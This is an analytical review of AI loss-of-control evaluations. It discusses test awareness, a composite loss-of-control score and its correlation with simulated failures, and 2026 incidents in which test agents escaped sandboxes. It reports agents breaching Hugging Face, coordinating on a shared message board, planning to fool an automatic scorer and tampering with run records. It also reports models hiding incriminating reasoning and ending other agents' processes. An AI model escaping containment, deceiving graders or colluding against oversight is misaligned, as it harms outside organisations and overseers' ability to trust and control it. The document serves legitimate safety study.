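The Claude results are just as hard to interpret. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 rank in the same order for continuing sabotage as on ExploitGym. But Opus 4.7's tendency to give up early, which lowered its ExploitGym score, might also explain why it never continued sabotage, in which case the result would have little to do with skill.

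The rate of completed supply-chain attacks also depends on skill, since a less skilled model with the same inclination would complete fewer. But AISI found that Astra also took more unsanctioned actions of any kind, which suggests that skill is not the whole explanation. The skill gap between the two models also varies by task. In Irregular's separate exercises, Astra succeeded on every vulnerability task and Sol on 85%, but their success rates at evading detection were nearly equal, at 52% and 51%. Anyone claiming that inclination rises with capability therefore needs to specify which capability they mean.

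OpenAI's next model is another case, though there is no rate to compare. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* connects the decision with the behaviour that AISI had simulated. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra within the previous month as better aligned than its predecessor, so an improvement in one model evidently doesn't guarantee the same in the next. The decision also shows that a developer was willing to hold back a product because of propensity tests. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was released publicly in November, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*.

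Researchers would need many models and several kinds of test to separate skill from inclination, and Huang and colleagues have attempted such a comparison with 13 models. The Astra results do show, however, that whether the better hacker oversteps more often depends on the situation.

### When a model recognises a test

All of these rates come from tests, and models often notice that they are being tested. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% at the high setting. Because of these figures, and because it had only three days of access, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

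The effect on a measured rate depends on what the model does when it recognises the test:

measured rate = a × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a model always behaves well in runs it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of the runs, a measured misbehaviour rate of 0.17% means a rate of 0.34% in the remaining runs, which is a small correction. If it recognises 95% of them, the rate in the remaining runs is 3.4%. If it recognises every run, the measurement puts no limit on how often it would misbehave elsewhere.

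Researchers usually estimate a from the model's written reasoning. In the Codex simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol when tasks in which either model showed this awareness were excluded, so expressed awareness does not explain its advantage, though unexpressed awareness might. OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it, so reasoning that doesn't mention a test is less informative about whether Astra was aware of one.

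AISI has tried to make its tests look more like normal use. In an earlier round of its sabotage tests, more realistic simulations of the working environment helped, but the tasks themselves were still recognisable as tests, and models could reliably tell them from ordinary work when asked. The four Claude models in the later study could too. The finding of zero spontaneous sabotage is therefore weak evidence about a model that has a reason to hide, although it may still be correct, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not consider the question unprompted. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that test results alone are therefore a weaker basis for policy than many current frameworks assume.

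Recognising a test can also raise the measured rate of attacks, because a model may do things to simulated people that it would not do to real ones. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly pointed out its flaws. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked out that its targets were simulated, the 29.2% rate would be much weaker evidence of what it would do to real people.

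A model's unwillingness to attack real people would be reassuring only if the model were good at telling them from simulated ones. In July 2026, during one of AISI's tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people whom it called "personas" in its reasoning. A core hypothesis in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) is that the model thought they were part of the simulation. An agent that makes this mistake can harm outsiders even if it would never knowingly attack a real person. Tests in which every target is simulated can't measure how often an agent would make this mistake.

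## A statistical test of whether component scores predict failures

Huang and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gave each of 13 models a set of tests that take fairly few resources to run, and combined the results into a loss-of-control score (LoC score). Models with higher scores tended to fail more often in longer simulations. The correlation between score and failure rate was 0.84, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

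Tests of whether scores predict outcomes are rare. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026), a paper on evaluating generative AI, criticizes how seldom people check benchmarks against the real-world outcomes they are supposed to represent.

The 13 models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and ten openly available models from Chinese developers. Five of the ten were versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

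### How the score works

The score comes from 29 tasks, which measure 13 aspects of a model's behaviour. Huang and colleagues group the aspects into three factors, similar to motive, means and opportunity:

- Misaligned motive (M) has five aspects and ten tasks. The aspects are curiosity beyond the assigned task, self-preservation, power-seeking, a bias in favour of AI systems, and sycophancy, which means seeking people's approval at the expense of truth or safety.
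- Harm-enabling capability (C) has three aspects and eight tasks. The aspects are autonomy, cyber capability, and capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.
- Monitoring evasion (E) has five aspects and eleven tasks, which test whether a model recognises oversight and can carry on in spite of it.

Each task gives a score from 0 to 1, and a higher score means more risk. The researchers average the tasks within each aspect, then the aspects within each factor, and multiply the three results:

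LoC = M × C × E

The LoC score is the product of three factor scores, so a model with factor scores of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5 would score 0.14, and a zero on any factor gives a zero overall. The 13 models scored between 0.06 and 0.17. These numbers are not probabilities, and they look low partly because multiplying fractions gives small results. A model that scored 0.5 on every factor would get only 0.125.

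Three of the eight capability tasks concern hacking:

- Cybersecurity knowledge: 600 multiple-choice questions.
- Capture-the-flag challenges: 200 problems for which the model writes a step-by-step solution. For cryptographic problems, it must also find the correct flag.
- Exploit writing: 200 tasks from CyberSecEval 4, a benchmark by Meta. The model writes an exploit, and an automatic grader runs it against the target program.

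Only the exploit task requires an attack that works against a running program, and none of the three tasks resembles AISI's cyber ranges. The three tasks together make up one third of the capability factor. Because the researchers average the aspects, a model with no hacking skill could still have a fairly high LoC score. If a model scored 0.6 on each of the three capability aspects and its hacking score then dropped to zero, C would fall from 0.6 to 0.4 and the LoC score would fall by a third. The formula therefore treats capability as necessary for loss of control, but other abilities can make up for a lack of hacking skill.

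Some of the motive tasks are also questionable. One of the two curiosity tasks counts how often a model asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous. An agent that asks before acting is usually easier to control, but asking raises its risk score.

### The failures in the simulations

The outcome is each model's failure rate on 400 simulated cases, split evenly across 20 scenarios. The cases within a scenario differ only in surface details. Each case runs in an isolated environment where the agent has tools such as a command line. In one scenario, an agent has to process a large file on a shared machine that is short of memory. Gemini 3 Pro freed memory by ending other agents' programs, although it could have changed its own program to use less.

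A case counts as a failure only if the agent completes the harmful action and the monitor, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, doesn't detect it. After the run, a separate copy of GPT-4.1 evaluates whether the harmful action took place. This evaluator has the full record of the agent's actions, a list of suspicious actions to look for, and access to the same environment. Because detected harmful actions don't count as failures, the failure rate understates how often models attempt harm.

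### How certain the correlation is

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. For 0.84 the share is about 71%. Another 13 models would give a somewhat different figure, and Huang and colleagues publish no confidence interval, the usual way to show how different it might be. A standard method called Fisher's transformation gives an approximate one:

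1. A correlation can't go above 1, so an estimate of 0.84 has more room to be wrong on one side than on the other. The transformation stretches the scale so that errors become roughly symmetrical. The formula is z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), where r is the correlation. For 0.84, z is about 1.22.
2. On the new scale, the typical size of the error depends only on the number of models, n. It is 1 / √(n − 3), which for 13 models is 1 / √10, or about 0.32.
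3. About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 typical errors of the true value. This gives a range of 1.22 ± 0.62, or 0.60 to 1.84.
4. Reversing the transformation turns these limits back into correlations of 0.54 and 0.95.

The true correlation could therefore be anywhere from moderate to almost perfect. The LoC score would account for 29% of the variation in failure rates at the lower limit and 90% at the upper limit. The whole interval is well above zero, so the result is unlikely to be due to luck.

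The calculation assumes that the models are independent, which they are not. The 13 models come from eight developers, and models from the same developer often share training data and methods. If the 13 provided only as much information as eight independent models, the interval would widen to between 0.33 and 0.97.

Correlations based on only a few models can mislead. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' rankings on several safety benchmarks for AI agents. Two of the benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but 0.02 across 18. A quarter of random draws of seven models from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A correlation of 0.84 across 13 models is much less likely to arise by chance, but its size could still change a good deal as researchers add models.

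Huang and colleagues designed each scenario around three aspects, one from each factor, so they could also calculate a separate LoC score for each scenario from those aspects. Across the 260 combinations of 13 models and 20 scenarios, these scores had a correlation of 0.57 with failure rates. Part of the drop from 0.84 is probably noise. If a model's true failure rate is 30%, a rate measured on 20 cases will typically be off by about 10 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for 400 cases. The 260 combinations are also not independent observations, since each model appears 20 times.

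Within some models, the score also indicated which scenarios were most likely to go wrong. The correlation across the 20 scenarios was 0.81 for Kimi-k2.5 and 0.82 for GLM-4.7, two models that the researchers chose as examples. A developer could use such a result to decide which scenarios to monitor most strictly.

The score can correlate highly with failures and still give the wrong failure rate. Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32% of cases, although no model had an LoC score above 0.17. If every model had failed twice as often, the correlation would have been the same. Developers also cannot use the score to establish that a particular deployment will fail, as 机器之心's *AI失控能否被提前观测？* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study, points out.

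### What the result says about hacking skill

Huang and colleagues do not report how failure rates correlate with the capability factor alone or with the three hacking tasks. The 0.84 is for the combined score, so it does not establish whether hacking tests predict failures well, poorly, or not at all.

The researchers argue that capability alone cannot explain the risk. Their main example is that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro have similar capability scores, but GPT-5.2 failed relatively rarely and Gemini 3 Pro more often. They attribute the difference to monitoring evasion. The example shows that capability doesn't determine the failure rate, but one pair of models is weak evidence of how well capability predicts it. Even if the correlation between capability and failure rate were 0.8, two models with identical capability would differ in failure rate by about two thirds of a standard deviation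 on average, assuming normally distributed rates.

A better argument comes from an experiment in which Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B further on examples meant to reduce its self-preservation, pro-AI bias and sycophancy. Its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%, while its average on five general benchmarks fell only from 86.2 to 85.7. The failure rate can therefore fall without much loss of general ability. However, the experiment covered only one model, and none of the five benchmarks tests hacking, so the training could have affected that skill unnoticed.

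Another comparison suggests that capability and motive can rise together. Three Qwen models generally scored higher on capability, especially autonomy, when run with extended written reasoning than without it, and their scores for misaligned motive were 18% to 33% higher. Comparing a model with itself avoids many of the differences that complicate a comparison of Astra with Sol. But the largest increase was in pro-AI bias, which the tasks measure by, for example, having the model choose between an AI and an equally competent person for a job. It is unclear how that bias relates to breaking out of a sandbox.

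The results by type of scenario give a little more information about hacking. Only six of the 20 scenarios have cyber capability as their capability aspect:

| What happens in the scenarios | Correlation between score and failure rate | Scenarios with a cyber aspect |
|---|---|---|
| A model expands its abilities beyond authorised limits | 0.51 | 1 of 5 |
| A model undermines competing agents | 0.55 | 3 of 5 |
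| A model pursues a hidden aim while appearing obedient | 0.62 | 2 of 5 |
| Several agents work together to get around restrictions | 0.64 | 0 of 5 |

The correlation was highest where hacking played no part in the score, so the method doesn't depend on hacking tests. The order of the four correlations means little, however, because their confidence intervals overlap. Each correlation is based on 65 pairs, and even if those pairs were independent, the intervals would be about 0.30 to 0.67 for the lowest and 0.47 to 0.77 for the highest. Some of the six cyber scenarios also need hardly any hacking skill. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, ended another program's process, which anyone with the right permissions can do with an ordinary command.

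Most of the 0.84 may well come from the monitoring-evasion scores. When a score is a product, the factor that varies most in proportion has the most influence on the ranking, and Huang and colleagues found that the models differed most in monitoring evasion. Capability scores for chemical, biological and nuclear harm varied much less, from 0.58 to 0.74. Scores for hacking and autonomy varied more than these, so they may also have contributed. Publishing a separate correlation for each factor would help show how much each one contributed.

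Wang, Han and colleagues measured something close to a capability-only correlation, but they used tests of general and scientific knowledge instead of hacking. They compared the scores with how often each model chose blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models, those with higher knowledge scores misbehaved more often, with a correlation of 0.44. Among 40 models the correlation was 0.16, though the difference could be due to chance. Models with similar knowledge scores also differed in safety depending on who had developed them. These results support the view that capability alone predicts behaviour poorly, at least when capability means knowledge. Neither study tested whether the same is true of hacking skill.

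### Whether the score and the failures are separate things

Huang and colleagues built the scenarios in the LoC study from the same aspects as the score, so some correlation between the score and the outcome was likely from the start. A scenario might combine self-preservation, cyber capability and deception, and its score multiplies the results for those three aspects. The outcome also requires the model to do the harmful thing, succeed at it and escape the monitor, three requirements that closely match those aspects.

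Wang, Han and colleagues treat a similar case more cautiously. They found a correlation of 0.72 between a benchmark of harmful agent tasks and a test of whether models give in to prompts designed to defeat their training. Both measure how readily models comply with harmful requests, so they take the correlation as a sign that the tests measure the same thing and do not claim that either measures safety in general.

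The LoC score and the failure rate might likewise both reflect how readily a model goes along with its prompt, because some of the scenario prompts push hard towards the harmful act. In one, the user asks the agent to analyse a piece of malicious software and delete it thoroughly, but the system prompt tells the agent to keep a hidden copy. The prompt for the shared-memory scenario describes shutting down rivals as a common way to compete. In another, the agent has ten minutes to get access to a database, but the normal procedure has a 48-hour backlog.

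An agent that keeps the hidden copy is following one instruction at the expense of another. That may be dangerous, but it is closer to misuse than to a model acting on its own initiative. The failure rate therefore mixes propensity with obedience to a bad instruction. Huang and colleagues reply in part that they based the scenarios on behaviour seen in earlier studies and specified the harmful actions in advance. Specifying the actions in advance guards against choosing the definition of failure after seeing the results, but it doesn't remove the pressure in the prompts.

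The failure rate depends on the monitor as well as the agent. When Huang and colleagues told the monitor, GPT-4.1, which kinds of evasion Qwen3.5-27B was best at, the failure rate in the competition scenarios fell from 48% to 37% without any change to the agent. GPT-4.1 is weaker than most of the models it was watching. Huang and colleagues defend this as standard practice in oversight research, where people expect to use weaker systems to watch stronger ones. GPT-4.1 also served as evaluator, and the paper reports no comparison of its verdicts with human ones. If it misjudged some models' actions more often than others', the ranking could be wrong.

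The formula uses only plain averages and a product. It has no weights fitted to the failure data, which are a common source of inflated correlations. A formula with many adjustable weights could have matched 13 models almost perfectly and then failed to predict the result for a fourteenth.

Huang and colleagues call the result prospective, meaning that the score forecasts failures before they happen. Psychologists usually reserve "predictive" validity for outcomes measured later than the score, and use "concurrent" validity when the two are measured at about the same time. The LoC study compares two sets of tests on the same finished models, which is closer to concurrent validity. The component tests may still be useful to a developer that wants to avoid running hundreds of long simulations.

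The test's external validity depends on whether the simulations resemble real deployments. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) defines external validity as whether abilities shown in a benchmark carry over to the intended setting. Huang and colleagues accept that their simulations are limited in this respect and say that the field needs more realistic ones, but they argue that nobody can safely wait for a real loss of control to test a prediction. They also acknowledge that multiplying the three factors leaves out finer interactions between them, and that the tasks will have to be updated as agents gain new tools.

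The strongest models in the study are already well behind GPT-6 Astra, and the relationship between score and failure might be different among models that can break into a defended network. Newer models may also respond differently to simulations, since suspecting a test could lower a model's failure rate whatever its score. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. This happened most in situations relevant to loss of control, such as resisting shutdown.

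### What a stronger study would measure

To test whether hacking scores predict loss of control, researchers would need to report those scores separately and compare them with simpler predictors, such as general ability or release date. They would also need more models. With 13 models, a study has less than an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation below about 0.7, so even a fairly useful hacking score could appear to have no predictive value. Using 50 independent models would lower that threshold to about 0.4 and narrow the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.84 to between 0.73 and 0.91.

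The hacking tests should include ranges hard enough to separate the best models. The researchers should also publish the scores before anyone collects the outcomes, and let a different group define those outcomes. That would prevent the overlap between score and scenario and make the result a prediction in the ordinary sense.

The best outcome data would come from real use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour, and understanding a system's risk requires studying actual deployments. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a scale that such a study could use. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in deployment, Level 3 is a consistent pattern across several deployments, and Level 5 is a fundamental breakdown of control. In August 2026, IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* placed three recent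 incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2. The study could check whether models with higher scores cause more incidents and whether those incidents are more severe.

A popular model will cause more incidents simply by doing more work, so researchers would need incident rates per task rather than raw counts, adjusted for the permissions each agent had and how closely people watched it. The Loss of Control Observatory recorded more than 300 cases in July 2026, as Профиль reported, but the posts it collects do not show how many tasks each model completed without trouble. Developers hold most of the information needed to calculate the adjusted rates.

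They would also need to know how often dangerous situations arise. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes multiplying a model's failure rate on a type of prompt by how common that type is in real use. Suppose one task in 10,000 resembled the LoC scenarios, and a model failed in 32% of those tasks, as Qwen3.5-27B did in the scenarios themselves. It would fail about 32 times in every million tasks. If such situations were a hundred times rarer, it would fail about once in every three million tasks.

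Measuring rates that low requires a lot of data. If a model completes 300,000 independent tasks without a serious incident, researchers can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below one in 100,000. A large developer could collect that many tasks for each of its own models, but comparing 50 models would require several developers to share their records and agree on what counts as an incident.

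## What happened when models under test reached real systems in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each found that AI agents taking hacking tests had acted against real people or organisations without being asked to. The cases are few, and the testers recorded them in different ways, so they can't replace a large study of whether hacking scores predict incidents. But people can compare these real outcomes with what the tests had suggested beforehand.

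### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets, while the company was using ExploitGym to measure its models' hacking ability. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to persist at long tasks and collaborate with other agents. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it ran the agents without the filters its products use to block dangerous cyber activity. The agents worked in a sandbox without direct internet access, but they got out through an internal server that supplied them with software packages.

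Agents had been misusing the server since May. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on online files it couldn't open. It attacked the server to try to get online, but failed. Four days later another agent left a note on the server asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some agents had reached the internet. An OpenAI team saw some of this activity around then. On 26 June agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it.

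The agents' traffic brought the server down on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator control, and resumed testing on 7 July. The incident managers did not yet understand that agents were leaving each other messages, or why that mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

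On 8 July, about a day after the repair, agents began using a different, previously unknown flaw in the server to reach the internet. The next day two agents gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox, and one of them then got past OpenAI's network controls.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them found a shared message board on the package server. One agent started the board late on 8 July by asking for ideas about a task it could not solve. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted on it, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

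The agents divided up the work. One agent with an unusually large budget sent out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the other agents useful information. METR thinks the group reached some results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run.

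On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed online and shared them on the board. The next day agents got Hugging Face's servers to disclose private data and later run the agents' own commands. In under 13 hours they went from running commands in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

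The incident ended partly by accident. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI still did not know either, and got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. Some of these agents ran on another internal model and had used keys left by earlier agents to take administrator control of part of the company's cloud. While investigating, staff found login details that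 matched those stolen from Hugging Face, and OpenAI made the connection public on 21 July.

The alert came eleven days after the first agents reached the internet. Although OpenAI was running the agents itself, this was close to the median of ten days that the Palisade replication study cites for companies to detect an intrusion. By 23 July OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work using the family of internal models, but on 29 July it found one more version and shut that down too.

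### What the agents were trying to achieve

The first explanation, reported by Fortune (2026) on 29 July, was that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass ExploitGym. OpenAI's technical report, published a month later, still describes the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions online.

METR gives a different motive for the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had been given a flaw that could not be used to capture the flag. Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the correct flag for any task without attacking anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would read the record of each run and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked so that they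 could fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI never ran that check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting their flags.

METR's explanation fits the evidence better, because an agent that already has the answer gains little from an answer key. The two motives may also have mattered at different times. The search for login details began when one agent found a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar benchmark and thought it might contain something useful.

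Working out how to deceive an assessor is more relevant to loss of control than looking up answers, which is ordinary cheating, because it acts against oversight. At least 20% of the agents in METR's data showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own runs. About 7% succeeded on a small scale, by making a record show a different command from the one they had run. However, the reasoning METR examined was always about fooling the automatic scorer, and OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. The agents discussed these plans openly in their written reasoning, which a human investigator could read.

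METR's account warrants caution. The investigators had about 1,300 records, most of them extremely long, and used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. Agents running on Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model misled the investigators. Sol also made mistakes that they missed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could remove confidential information from the report. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's model. It did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

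### Cases in which the internet was already open

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. It found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' data (Fowler, 2026, *Fragments*). According to the commentator daveshap, the tests were run with an outside evaluator, Irregular, and the models had been led to believe that every system they could reach was simulated. Mistakes in the set-up meant that some of the systems were real, so the models reached them without breaking out of anything. By the same account, Anthropic considered this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Meta also said that one of its models had attacked an outside target during testing, reportedly in the same kind of exercise.

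AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and turned off some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. On 28 July it noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. It found that agents in 10 of 122 runs had acted without authorisation against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. All the attempts failed, and AISI knew of no harm to anyone, according to its technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

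| Case | How agents reached outside systems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke out through previously unknown flaws | Took over parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| Anthropic | Mistakes in the set-up of the tests | Gained access to data at three organisations |
| AISI | Testers gave them internet access | Attempted 19 actions, none successful |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Found a gap in the network controls | Reached the internet from a supposedly isolated sandbox |

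A US security firm reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had escaped. According to daveshap, it escaped without breaking any software, because the controls on outgoing traffic had failed and it used the access it found.

The models therefore needed hacking skill to get out only in OpenAI's case. In the other three cases, a model that scored zero on every test of sandbox escape could still have reached the internet. Skill mattered more once the models were out. Anthropic's models got into real organisations' systems, while AISI's agents tried and failed, though it is unclear whether they lacked the skill or had chosen better-defended targets.

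### Why the rates can't be compared

Anthropic's three breaches came from a reported 141,006 test runs, or about 2 per 100,000. AISI's 10 runs out of 122 are about 8%, a rate nearly 4,000 times as high. The two figures measure different things, so the gap does not by itself show that AISI's tests were badly flawed or that Anthropic missed most of its incidents.

Anthropic's three cases are successful breaches, whereas AISI counted every run in which an agent took unsanctioned action against a real target, whether or not it worked. None of AISI's 122 runs was a successful breach. With so few runs, the true rate of successful breaches could be as high as about 2.5%, which is compatible with 2 per 100,000.

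AISI's agents also had internet access, while in many of Anthropic's runs the model presumably had no route to a real system. If only 1,000 of the 141,006 runs had such a route, the rate among them would be 0.3%, about 140 times the overall figure. AISI's 122 runs also covered just two challenges, so its 8% may reflect those challenges as much as the models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, but that shows it was more prone to them than Sol only if the two models had similar numbers of runs.

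OpenAI's incident is even harder to express as a rate. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of them, but they did not decide independently. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined in. In their written reasoning, agents often noted that the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined because they expected the results to help everyone on the board and were generally inclined to help other agents.

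This makes it risky to extrapolate from tests of single agents. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent in 10,000 would start a message board on its own initiative. A test of 1,000 separate agents would have a 90% chance of seeing none do so. But in a batch of 30,000, the chance that at least one starts a board is about 95%, and after that the outcome depends mostly on how readily the others join. The real behaviour was probably less rare, since agents had set up a different board five hours before the main one.

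### What people had predicted

According to a 22 July article in Fortune (2026), AI safety researchers and policy analysts had warned for years about such incidents, and others had often dismissed the warnings as hypothetical or alarmist. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy institute's analysis, cites media reports that OpenAI had been warned that its way of training models could lead to an incident like this one. Such warnings deserve some credit, but they are hard to score as forecasts if they don't give a date or a probability.

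Hacking tests had predicted part of what happened. The ExploitGym results, which were public before the incident, showed that the leading models could turn known flaws into working attacks. IAPS also describes an earlier test in which a Claude model broke out of its sandbox after a simulated user told it to, but did not go on to hack anyone else. So there was already good evidence that models could break out when asked, but no estimate of how often they would do it unasked.

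OpenAI's ExploitGym runs could not have provided advance warning about the internal model either, because the agents escaped while the runs were still measuring that model's ability. Even a correct capability level, the rating that developers assign to a model under their safety frameworks, would have been of limited help. It describes a model's abilities, and several details of the incident show that these are a poor guide to how the model will behave.

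Scores don't show how agents respond to impossible tasks, because an agent that gives up and one that attacks another company both get zero. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. On average, each unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as each of the others.

In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's rate of attacks on infrastructure outside its ExploitGym task could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. Changing the instructions doesn't reduce a model's hacking ability enough to explain such a fall. The longer an agent worked on a task, the more likely it was to join the message board. To measure the limits of a model's ability, testers use hard tasks, large budgets and few restrictions,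 and in this case those conditions also made unauthorised action more likely.

Training probably mattered as well. The internal model and Sol were similar in size, but the internal model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI has not published how many agents of each model it launched, so outsiders can't tell which was more likely to join. But the internal model had repeatedly earned rewards for getting around obstacles. In one training task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, which the site gave it no way to set. It took control of the machine, changed the time, and got the reward. OpenAI later found that this sort of probing had become more common during one training run. That trend comes much closer to predicting the incident than a hacking score does, but OpenAI looked for it only afterwards.

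Scores for single agents can also understate what a group can do. Sol never solved AISI's Zero Energy range. But at Hugging Face, one Sol agent ran code on a production server by repeating a method another agent had used, and a different one read protected data with a login from the message board.

Behavioural experiments had come closer than hacking tests to predicting what the agents would do. Agents that could not solve their tasks behaved much like the losing models that tampered with the game in Palisade's chess experiment. But the experiment gave no sign that hundreds of agents would cooperate, and nobody could have used it to calculate the risk to Hugging Face.

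AISI's agents began acting against outsiders on 25 July, four days after OpenAI announced that its own agents had done so. Despite this precedent, the behaviour of AISI's agents was more severe than AISI had anticipated, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

### Alignment failure or security failure

People who have studied the incidents disagree about what mainly went wrong. Many AI safety researchers blame the agents' alignment. OpenAI describes the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one. If alignment was the main failure, a better sandbox would not fix the underlying problem, because the agents would still be inclined to continue with actions they had themselves identified as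 out of scope.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, told a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September that he thinks the problem will grow (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He expects companies that automate AI research to have swarms hundreds of times larger than the thousand or so agents involved here. People would then depend on explanations written by AI systems to understand what the agents were doing. METR's staff already had to do this on a small scale in their investigation, when they relied on Sol to make sense of what Sol and another model had done.

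Many software and security specialists see a more ordinary failure. Fowler, a software engineer, compares the incidents to a virus escaping from a laboratory and blames developers for insufficient controls. Much in OpenAI's own report supports him. Many of the agents shared one set of login details for the package server, and staff let a test continue after tracing suspicious activity to it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term in its title from the study of industrial disasters, where a "normal accident" is one that a complex, tightly connected system can be expected to produce eventually.

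The security view has also reached the courts. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The group wants a court order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the case has no merit. At the Senate hearing the next day, subcommittee chairman Josh Hawley argued that companies should pay for damage their AI systems cause. That rule would apply whether the damage came from a badly trained model or a badly built sandbox.

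Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a position between the two in an essay for AI as Normal Technology. They agree with the security specialists that OpenAI failed to use known methods that would have prevented the attack. But they don't think controlling agents is a solved problem, because the methods will have to improve as agents do. They would rather put additional effort into control, meaning safeguards outside the model, than into alignment, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also admit that they gave too little attention to dangers during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly models could get better at hacking.

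The disagreement is partly about whether it is more promising to make agents stay within their instructions or to make the sandbox secure, since either would have prevented the harm in July. OpenAI's attempted repair counts against the view that ordinary security is sufficient, because OpenAI fixed one flaw and the agents were using another within days. But OpenAI could have ended the episode in June by stopping the test when the alert came, which would have required no progress in alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor's position fits these facts well. It also leaves a clear use for hacking scores, as a guide to how strong the safeguards need to be.

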